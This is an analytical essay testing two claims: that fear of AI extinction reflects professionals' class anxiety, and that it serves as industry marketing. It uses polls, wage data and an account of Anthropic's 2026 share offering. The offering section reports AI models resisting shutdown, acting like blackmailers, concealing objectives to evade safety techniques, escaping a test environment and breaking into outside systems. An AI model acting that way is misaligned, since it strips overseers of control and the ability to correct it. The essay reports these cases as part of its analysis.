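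Wiener's 1960 article also discusses a slave. He writes that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He imagines a clever Greek philosopher who is enslaved to a duller Roman and controls his master's actions. The slave in this article threatens the master, whereas the mechanical slave in the letter to Reuther competed with free workers and dragged down their wages. Wiener held both fears and argued for each separately, although Blix and Glimmer assign them to different classes.

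Wiener's record counts against the claim that fear of machines is a substitute for fear of capitalism. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) accused industrialists of "propaganda" for insisting that new technology was no business of the government. He also offered a union his help against mass unemployment. Since he criticized industrialists openly, he had no need to disguise a fear of capitalism as a fear of machines. When he went on to warn about machines that defeat their makers' purposes, he most likely meant it literally.

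### The online movement

The modern argument took shape on mailing lists and blogs in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, in 2000. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the institute's case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's intelligence explosion. The institute was funded by donations, including some from the technology investor Peter Thiel, so its staff had a financial interest in people taking the danger seriously. But most people who argued about it online, many of them teenagers by Villarreal's account, earned nothing from it.

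The AI companies came later. Ben Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to create the laboratories now building AI. If so, the companies grew partly out of the fear and can't have invented it to sell their products. They may still have helped to spread it since, but the history before 2010 can't show whether they did.

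The reading based on class society in general is harder to test this way, because Butler, Turing, Good and Wiener all lived in societies with employers and workers, and Butler and Wiener both wrote about slaves. A defender of the position claim could add that most people who gave these warnings did intellectual work for a living, as Cave and the Ehrenreichs might lead us to expect. But so do most people who publish arguments about machines, including those who think there is nothing to fear.

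Landau-Taylor's own explanation is a stronger objection to the class reading. He argues that during the Industrial Revolution and the later nineteenth century, when factories and trains were changing ordinary lives, the public didn't fear that technology would end civilisation, and that such fears became popular only after the First World War had shown what industrial weapons could do. Class conflict was intense throughout the earlier period, so it can't by itself explain why the alarm began when it did. A Marxist could point to the Russian Revolution of 1917, three years before Čapek finished his play, and to his robots' appeal to "Robots throughout the world". Landau-Taylor could reply that these robots had served as soldiers, and that Dr Gall curses Europe for teaching them to fight. Neither the war nor the revolution has an obvious counterpart in late 2022, when the fear of AI reached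 a mass public after the release of a chatbot.

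## Surveys of who fears AI

Once fear of AI had spread to the general public, pollsters could test the position claim by finding out who felt it. If the claim is right, people who do oversight work should fear losing control of AI more than other people do, even among people who know equally much about AI. The comparison has to account for knowledge because better-paid people tend to hear more about AI, so managers who worry more than their staff may simply have learned something worrying.

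General questions about AI can't test this critique because they don't show what people are afraid of. When King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in Britain in April 2026, 41 per cent agreed that they were afraid of AI, but someone who agrees may be thinking of losing their job, faked videos or extinction. The answers offered also affect the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. But only 9 per cent chose the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, partly because many people choose a middle option when they have one.

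The position claim is about the fear that AI will escape human control, which is different from fearing for one's own job or expecting other people to lose theirs. A person can have any of these worries without the others.

### Fear for jobs

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is especially useful here because it divides workers by type of job. The survey covered 1,397 American adults, 800 of them employed, interviewed by telephone in March 2026. The table gives percentages by type of job and by yearly household income. The income figures cover all adults, except those in the first row, which cover only employed adults.

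| | White-collar | Blue-collar | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 to $200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 32 | 22 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 21 |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 71 | 73 | 72 | 76 | 71 | 63 |
| Unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor | 88 | 81 | 75 | 84 | 85 | 85 |

White-collar workers are more likely to fear for their own jobs, but only because more of them are "somewhat" concerned. In both groups, 9 per cent are "very" concerned. Thirty per cent of workers are "very" or "somewhat" concerned whether or not they have a four-year degree, and people in the richest households worry least.

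The two types of worker almost agree about mass job loss. Pew Research Center (2026) asked a similar question in June, about whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next twenty years. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 71 per cent of the 3,488 adults surveyed expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Most people who expect fewer jobs don't expect to lose their own. In the Quinnipiac survey, 70 per cent of adults foresaw fewer jobs, while 69 per cent of workers had little or no concern about their own.

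A poll for the news service The Center Square suggests the opposite pattern on education. It surveyed 2,585 registered voters in June 2026. AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of those with a high school education or less were very concerned about AI replacing their jobs, compared with 36 per cent of all voters. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 10 per cent of workers were very concerned about their own jobs. The Center Square's chart is titled "Concerns About AI Replacing Workers", so some of its respondents may have been thinking of other people's jobs.

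Some professionals do feel this fear intensely. *AI anxiety is so widespread* (Barry, 2026) describes how Chris Brockett, a veteran Microsoft researcher, went to hospital with what he thought was a heart attack just after seeing a program that could do nearly everything he had spent decades learning. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that being good at writing code was part of his identity and that he found it a bit threatening to think of machines doing it far better. Both stories illustrate the wounded pride that Blix and Glimmer describe, but the two men spoke openly about the threat to their skills and did not turn it into a story about the end of the world.

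### Fear of extinction

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI range from about a quarter to about three quarters, depending on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of them named AI as one of their two most important issues.

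These results are compatible. People can be very concerned about an outcome they think improbable because it would be so bad, or think it probable and still be preoccupied with the price of food. For the position claim, it matters whether a survey measures concern or estimated probability. A manager who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and loses sleep over it seems to have the anxiety that Blix and Glimmer have in mind, unlike one who puts it at 50 per cent and rarely thinks about it.

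For several years, the polling firm YouGov has asked people how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. In 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the figure had fallen to 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs, even though AI had become better at office work. It rose again in 2025.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Someone who holds the position claim might answer that liberals are more often professionals, whose work AI has only recently begun to threaten, which would explain why they were no more worried than conservatives in 2023. But conservative managers face the same AI, so one would expect their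 worry to have raised the conservative figure at least a little.

People who have worked in the technology industry seem about as worried as adults in general. In another survey, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that any technology, AI or otherwise, would end the human race. Of those who had ever worked in the industry, 43 per cent said yes, compared with 41 per cent of all adults.

The most direct evidence on class comes from a smaller study, described in Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking recruited 403 Americans online, explained sixteen possible harms from AI to them, and asked them to rate their concern about each from 0 to 4. Social class, household income, education, political views and knowledge of AI were all poor predictors of a person's average concern. A statistical model that combined these with age, sex, religion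 and other traits explained only 8 per cent of the variation in that average.

The harms included superintelligence, and again the researchers found no notable link with class, income or education. They called a correlation notable if it was statistically significant and stronger than 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for little more than 2 per cent of the variation, so a large effect of class would have shown up in this sample, though a small one might not. The only trait with a notable correlation was spirituality, at 0.20. However, the researchers didn't ask whether people supervised others, and class is only a rough guide to that.

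Clearer Thinking's results also bear on the substitution claim, that worry about superintelligence is disguised worry about capitalism. Participants read a description of superintelligence that gave the example of a machine told to "make as much money as possible", which ends up taking over every resource on the planet. Chiang and Blix and Glimmer think people recognise something very like this machine from their own lives. Yet superintelligence ranked thirteenth of the sixteen, below job losses (fourth) and inequality (eleventh), although the scores from fourth place to fifteenth were close together. Conservatives were less concerned than progressives about inequality but no less concerned about superintelligence, whereas if the substitution claim were true, one would expect the same people to have both worries. By September 2026 YouGov's figures showed a political divide over extinction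 as well, so this evidence has weakened.

### Taking orders from software

Blix and Glimmer start their explanation of the fear with the thought of being treated like a warehouse worker under the cameras. Quinnipiac asked about a similar situation, having an AI supervisor that would assign tasks and set schedules. White-collar workers were more likely to refuse, by 88 per cent to 81, which is the direction Blix and Glimmer would predict.

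The difference is small, though. If the 800 workers in the survey divided evenly between the two types of job, the result for each type would have a margin of error of about six points. Income could also explain the difference. In households with less than $50,000 a year, 20 per cent of people would accept an AI supervisor, compared with 11 to 13 per cent in richer ones, and people who badly need a job can't be as particular about who supervises them. Four in five blue-collar workers would refuse too, so the dislike is evidently not limited to people of high rank.

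The position claim also predicts that people with oversight work will favour remedies that keep human judgment in charge, because these would protect their jobs. But large majorities of Americans favour such remedies. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 92 per cent of people in households with incomes under $50,000 and 93 per cent of those in households over $200,000 wanted a human to take part, alone or with the AI, though few of them can have had radiology jobs to protect.

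### Does fear for one's job lead to fear of extinction?

If professionals express their insecurity at work as a fear of extinction, the two worries should go together in the same person. Published totals can't show whether they do, but they can set a limit. When one percentage of people fear extinction and another percentage don't fear for their jobs, the overlap is at least

(percentage who fear extinction) + (percentage who don't fear for their jobs) − 100.

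In YouGov's survey at the end of 2024, at least 8 per cent of adults (36 + 72 − 100) worried about extinction but not about their own jobs or hours. Quinnipiac's figures for 2026 give a much larger minimum of 42 per cent, since 73 per cent were concerned about human survival and 69 per cent of workers were unconcerned about their jobs. That minimum is rough, because the survival figure covers all adults in September and the jobs figure covers only workers in March. Even if concern about jobs had risen from 30 to 40 per cent in between, the minimum would still be 33 per cent. Many people therefore seem to worry about human survival but not about their own work.

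In 2025, YouGov found that concern about AI causing human extinction had risen since March, while fewer people than before expected AI to cut the number of jobs in their own industry.

People who fear for their jobs may still be more likely than others to fear extinction. Clearer Thinking's participants each rated both job losses and superintelligence, so a researcher could calculate the correlation, which the published article doesn't give. A positive correlation would be hard to interpret, because some people worry about everything. It would help to compare it with the correlation for a worry unrelated to work, such as AI scams. If fear for jobs predicted fear of extinction no better than fear of scams did, the link would probably come from a general tendency to worry.

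A defender of Blix and Glimmer could object that people who have hidden a fear from themselves won't report it to a pollster. Someone unconsciously afraid for her job might say that her job is safe and that humanity is doomed. To test this, researchers need a measure of threat that doesn't rely on self-reports, such as wages.

### Whose pay is falling behind

Economists at the investment firm Apollo compared wages in 321 American occupations before and after 2023. They measured exposure to AI from records of how people used Claude, Anthropic's model, and classed eleven occupations as highly exposed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* that inflation-adjusted wages in these occupations grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 than in occupations with little exposure. Employment didn't change significantly.

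The slowdown was worst for the lowest paid:

| Wage quartile | Slowdown in wage growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 10.7 |
| Second | 5.4 |
| Third | 4.0 |
| Highest | No significant effect |

Management and professional jobs showed a decline of 4.1 per cent, and blue-collar jobs showed no effect. Only eleven occupations were highly exposed, so each estimate depends on a handful of them. The management and professional category also combines people who supervise others with people who do not.

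People's fears for their own jobs fit this pattern fairly well. White-collar workers are more worried than blue-collar workers, and the richest are the least worried. This suggests that many people judge their own prospects sensibly, so there is less reason to suspect a disguised fear. Attitudes to AI in general also fit. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Among adults in upper-income families, 24 per cent expected AI to affect them badly over the next twenty years, compared with 32 per cent in middle-income and lower-income families.

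Wages are only part of a professional's economic position. Lichtenberg also reports an analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, which found that median pay is $97,000 in occupations highly exposed to AI and $46,000 in those with little exposure. But the top fifth of earners own shares worth about six times their yearly income from work, while the bottom two fifths own shares worth roughly one year's pay. A well-paid manager may lose a raise to AI but gain more than that from the AI companies in her pension fund. Anyone who attributes her fears to her economic interests therefore has to specify whether they mean her interests as an employee or as a shareholder.

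Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of revolutions, also expects AI to threaten people with advanced degrees, but he predicts a different reaction. He argues that poor and angry workers need leaders from a frustrated part of the elite, which he calls a counter-elite, to make a revolution. A counter-elite tends to form when a society produces more ambitious graduates than it has good positions for. He worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010, and new law graduates' salaries now cluster around $190,000 and, for a larger group, $60,000. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work, and warns that such situations usually end in revolution, civil war or both.

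If the position claim is right, threatened professionals should fear AI itself, whereas Turchin's account implies that they should turn against the people in charge. Americans in general seem more worried about the people. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen to 27 per cent in 2026, with an especially sharp drop among adults under thirty.

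It is less clear whether graduates lead this distrust, as Turchin's theory requires. In March, 54 per cent of Americans with a degree told Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, compared with 43 per cent of those without one. But people without degrees more often said they didn't know enough to answer, and among those who gave an opinion, about nine in ten in both groups felt unrepresented. The wage evidence for Turchin's theory is also mixed. Lichtenberg cites research by IESE Business School showing that starting pay at firms exposed to AI fell most for junior staff and held steady or rose for senior staff, which fits Turchin's picture of young people shut out of good careers. But in Apollo's figures the lowest-paid workers, who are not a frustrated elite, have lost the most.

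### What else could explain a difference

Even if a poll found that managers feared losing control of AI more than their staff did, rank might not be the reason, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as age. In June 2026, Pew found that 55 per cent of adults under thirty were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 39 per cent two years earlier, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 had dropped from 56 to 47 per cent. Few people under thirty have had time to become senior managers, so a comparison that ignored age could make managers look calmer than their rank alone would.

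Sex could have a similar effect wherever most managers are men. Among workers in Quinnipiac's March survey, 39 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men were concerned about their jobs becoming obsolete, a wider gap than the one between white-collar and blue-collar workers. Politics matters more for the larger dangers. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

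Knowledge of AI is harder to control for. In Pew's February survey, 60 per cent of upper-income adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 44 per cent of lower-income adults. In Quinnipiac's March survey, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who felt they knew hardly anything. But Pew found that people who had heard a lot were no more likely to expect harm to society than people who had heard a little, and Clearer Thinking found no effect of knowledge. All three relied on people's own estimates of what they knew. An anxious manager may also read about AI because she is anxious, and comparing her only with equally well-read people would then hide some of the effect of her position.

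Experts' views are a poor guide to how knowledge of AI affects opinions about it, because most experts also have a stake in it. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States. Experts may be more hopeful because they understand AI better, or because they earn their living from it. Those who expect great benefits may still see some risk of extinction.

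### A survey that could settle it

Quinnipiac groups people by white-collar and blue-collar jobs, and Pew groups them by income, so neither isolates managers. A better survey would ask people how many others they supervise, whether they can discipline them, set their pay or dismiss them, and whether software assigns or evaluates the respondent's own work. Job titles wouldn't be enough. Lichtenberg describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers by researchers at the St. Louis Fed, in which standard scores for each occupation's exposure to AI explained only about half the variation in who used it. Medical secretaries, for example, used AI far less than the scores predicted.

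The crucial comparison would be between managers and professionals who have similar pay and education but supervise nobody. If both groups were equally afraid, their schooling or income might explain the fear, but supervising people could not. Including low-paid supervisors, such as warehouse shift leaders, would help separate the effect of authority from that of income. To detect a difference as small as 50 per cent against 45, researchers would need around 1,600 people in each group, about twice the total number of workers in Quinnipiac's sample.

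Respondents would estimate the probability that AI escapes human control and say separately how much this worries them. They would answer the same questions about losing their own jobs, about mass unemployment and about a danger unrelated to work. The researchers would vary the order at random, since a question about layoffs might put people in a gloomy mood for the next one. A short factual quiz would measure knowledge better than asking people how much they think they know. The researchers could then estimate

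fear of losing control = a + b × oversight work + c × knowledge + d × other traits,

where the other traits include age, sex, politics, pay and wealth. The number b is the difference that remains between people who supervise and similar people who don't. The position claim predicts that b is clearly above zero, and larger where software has begun to do managers' work. A value close to zero in a sample of this size would count heavily against it.

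A separate sample of AI researchers could help to distinguish the effects of knowledge from those of self-interest. Researchers in companies and universities often have similar training, but those in companies are more likely to own shares in an AI firm. If the two groups understood the technology equally well but gave very different estimates of the danger, there would be reason to suspect that self-interest had affected someone's judgment. It would not necessarily be the company researchers', since a professor may have grants or a reputation that depend on AI being considered dangerous.

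A single survey could not show whether managing people makes someone afraid or whether cautious people become managers. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people every year, as some gained a team, some lost one, and some had employers who introduced software that rates managers. If the position claim is right, people promoted into management should grow more afraid of losing control of AI than equally well-informed colleagues who were not promoted, and their fear should rise further when the software starts to rate them.

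## Anthropic's 2026 share offering and the claim that extinction warnings sell AI

In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. Ten weeks later, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. If the doom narrative spreads because it benefits the firms that repeat it, a company about to go public should have stood to gain more from it than almost anyone.

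The suspicion dates back to at least 2023. In March of that year, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Readers wondered why people who thought their product might end humanity kept making it. One answer was that the warning made the product sound powerful, but this doesn't explain why academics with no product also signed.

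### From a resignation to a stock market listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent American regulators a draft of its Form S-1, the document a company must file before it first sells stock to the public. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. By then, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

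On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, posted on X that he was leaving. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), said Coxon was right. Hubinger, who kept his job, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to the website The State of AI, he added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

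Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the Associated Press counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in the more than 250 pages filed by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI. Anthropic's filing, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), reports concerns inside and outside the company that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised such systems, or let them "operate with a high degree of autonomy". Anthropic also warns that they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

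Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic admits its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also says that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that the company discloses that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Four of Anthropic's models had also broken into real outside systems during security tests, although the company found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set them.

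On 10 November Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it raised the offering to 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. Roughly $2 billion of that went to selling shareholders and the rest to the company. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed that day at just over $97.

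Eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He wrote in an essay that no particular incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for a block on models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

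### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that an app can control people's minds, for example, accepts the maker's boast about how well it works. The left-wing writer Richard Seymour applies the word to the industry's own staff in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). When insiders say that their work could end humanity, he argues, they are also saying that it matters more than anything else and deserves a huge share of society's resources. They can even use the danger to justify carrying on, on the grounds that worse people will build AI if conscientious people don't.

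Seymour thinks belief in the danger rests on a confusion. He says a language model is a fixed mathematical function, and researchers who say it has a goal are only describing a regular pattern in its output. Believers in doom then treat that description as a cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. The distinction between a description and a cause is real, but as in the reply to Farrell and Shalizi, a system can be dangerous without having goals in the full human sense.

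In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argues that stories of escaped AI agents bring press coverage and impress potential investors, while the environmental damage done by AI companies is the greater threat. The news site Zeteo published the essay as one half of a debate with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who argued that the threat from AI is real.

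Coxon had tried to prevent this reading by writing that his warning was no marketing stunt. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He jokes that a technology that can wipe out civilisation can surely deal with some work emails. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the open letter of March 2023.

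Serazio's other research fits poorly with the claim that extinction warnings sell AI. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If danger made AI attractive to buyers, companies would probably use it somewhere in their paid advertising. He could answer that households and investors respond to different pitches, but then his claim would apply only to investors and would need evidence about them.

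In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball is more interested in authority than in sales. He complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that people who make a technology know best. He blames companies for promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and thinks they now seem to believe it. He is right that Hubinger's 10 per cent deserves questioning, because readers can't recalculate it. But that doesn't show that the industry imposed the whole story, as the magazine's summary of his article claims, and Ball himself traces earlier warnings to Bostrom and Stephen Hawking.

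### Deliberate marketing and sincere belief

Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sale "intentional or not". Both therefore argue that the warnings are useful without accusing executives of fraud. An executive can share the fear he spreads and do well partly because other people find it impressive.

A profitable belief can become common at the top of an industry without anyone lying. Suppose some researchers think AI is so dangerous that nobody should build it, while others think it is just as dangerous but safer in their own hands. Only the second group can found AI companies, recruit idealists and raise billions. Members of the first group who join a company will probably leave. After ten years, most of the prominent people worried about AI will also believe they ought to be building it.

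This kind of selection casts doubt on only part of what they believe. MIRI's staff think AI is dangerous and want a ban, so people can believe in the danger without a financial motive. The financial motive is tied to the further belief that responsible people should build AI anyway, which Amodei expressed in his November essay when he wrote that authoritarian states must not get there first. By the test for debunking a belief, readers have more reason to be suspicious of executives' claim that they must press ahead than of their claim that the technology is dangerous.

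Coxon kept the first belief but gave up the second, so he resigned. People who resign lose their salary and usually any shares they haven't yet earned, so it is hard to see his warning as promotion for the company. Fortune counts at least five notable resignations over safety, or mass statements about it, at leading AI companies since 2023. Hubinger's case is less clear, because he stayed and Seymour describes his statement as officially approved. But Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for the problem it had set out to solve, which would not reassure customers who choose Anthropic for its caution.

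Critics also noted that the warnings came close to the share sale, but this shows very little, because five and a half months passed between the draft filing and the first day of trading, and any warning in that time would have looked well timed. AI companies also raise money almost continuously. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had made the charge before Coxon resigned, citing the historic sums that Anthropic and OpenAI were raising. To find out whether warnings cluster around fundraising, someone would have to count them month by month over several years, including the quiet months.

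### Did Anthropic use the danger to sell its shares?

Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A prospectus is poor evidence of this, because the law requires companies to list what could go wrong, and a full list protects them if shareholders later sue. After the company's head of alignment had publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, leaving the subject out would have been reckless. The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could talk about extinction with almost no consequences and set itself apart from its rivals by doing so, but its officers and directors had to sign the filing.

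The length of the warnings is also a poor guide. Mills's article charts how many words technology companies devoted to risk in such filings. Anthropic used the most, at 69,800, and Meta used 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, and hardly anyone expects quantum computers to cause human extinction. Much of Anthropic's list concerns ordinary problems, such as keeping staff and paying for computing power.

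Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is himself very worried about extinction, read the filing closely and concluded the opposite of what the critics claim. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot". It mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as a routine engineering problem. Amodei's blunter public remarks support this reading. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, whereas investors read that "concerns have been raised". The company was much more direct about the benefits, telling investors that AI would transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had.

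If Anthropic's managers believed that fear of extinction raised the price of its shares, they passed up their best opportunity to use it. They may have kept the frightening remarks to interviews and essays because lawyers would object to them in a filing. The training delay is a better test, since the company also chose its timing. If the managers had expected investors to reward visible caution, they could have announced the delay before setting the share price. They announced it after raising the money, which suggests either that they feared it would put buyers off or that it had nothing to do with the sale.

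The delay also set Anthropic back. The company says in the filing that its success depends largely on developing the best models, and six weeks is a long time when competition is close. But cancelling the model would have set it back much further, and Anthropic had just raised about $79 billion, so it could afford the delay.

### What investors said

Two days after Coxon's post, the news site Axios asked people in finance whether talk of extinction worried them. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) presents the argument that if models are powerful enough to threaten humanity, companies and governments will have to buy AI to protect themselves, which is good for anyone who sells it. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, added that the attention was welcome for a company about to present its shares to investors.

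This is the best evidence for the usefulness claim because it supplies a mechanism, but the mechanism fits some dangers better than others. A bank that fears hackers with AI can buy AI to find the holes in its own software first. It can't buy similar protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls, which is the danger MIRI warns about. So a company might gain from warnings about cyberattacks, but warnings of extinction would help it only if buyers confused the two dangers or took the risk of extinction simply as a sign that AI is powerful.

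Others whom Axios interviewed gave the subject less weight. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit rating firm S&P, said that investors don't care about the AI apocalypse and that the question doesn't necessarily come up in his meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried far more about an operational failure, like the faulty update that wiped out a good part of the security firm CrowdStrike's market value. If most investors are like those Sarma describes, the doom narrative neither helps nor harms a share sale, and their money can't explain why the narrative spread.

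Alarm could also cost shareholders a great deal. Paul Kedrosky, himself an investor, told Axios that some people feared alarm would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and so dilute theirs. Nolan's account of the filing lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks. Congress might go further. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced research until the country had strict safety rules. Phillips writes for the same magazine as Seymour, and objects to colleagues on the left who dismiss such alarm as criti-hype. An industry that wanted only to look powerful would take a considerable risk by persuading legislators that its product should be illegal, though the size of that risk depends on how well its lobbyists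 can block the bill.

### What a share price can and cannot show

A caption in Seymour's article correctly notes that talk of extinction hasn't hurt business. Newspapers had reported the filing's language about existential risk by 29 September, when The Straits Times published *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Seven weeks later, investors bought more shares than Anthropic had first offered, at a higher price. But to show that the warnings attracted investors, one would need to know how much the company would have fetched without such warnings. SpaceX, with less than half as many pages of risks, went public in June at $1.75 trillion, more than Anthropic's value at its offer price, but it also has a successful rocket business.

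Even a price that rose on the day of a warning would be hard to interpret, because extinction makes every investment worthless. Suppose a share is worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent should pay

0.9 × $100 = $90.

A warning then convinces her that AI is both more powerful and more dangerous than she thought. She now expects the share to be worth $150 if humanity survives, and puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent. She should pay

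0.8 × $150 = $120.

The risk of extinction has doubled and the share price has risen by a third. The investor has no reason to move her money into a supermarket chain, because those shares would be just as worthless after an extinction. The price rose because of what she learned about the machine's abilities, which the company could have shown by publishing test results, without mentioning extinction. A high share price therefore doesn't show whether investors take the risk of extinction seriously.

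Share prices also move for other reasons. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and slipped to about $97 within half an hour, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.3 per cent over the day. Someone who bought at the opening had lost about 13 per cent by the close, without any apparent change in investors' views about superintelligence.

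Estimates of Anthropic's total value vary by hundreds of billions of dollars. Ortutay's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) gives over $1.3 trillion at a higher share price of about $97, so the two must have counted the shares differently. He also notes that people had earlier expected $2 trillion. A critic could cite the first-day gain as evidence that doom warnings raised Anthropic's value, and an opponent could cite the shortfall from $2 trillion, but neither figure isolates the effect of the warnings. Tangermann also mentions upheaval at the chipmaker Nvidia, worries about debt, and the election of legislators who oppose data centres.

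The rise on news of the training delay looks more promising, since it followed a single announcement. Economists usually study such events by estimating

unusual return = share's return − (b × market's return),

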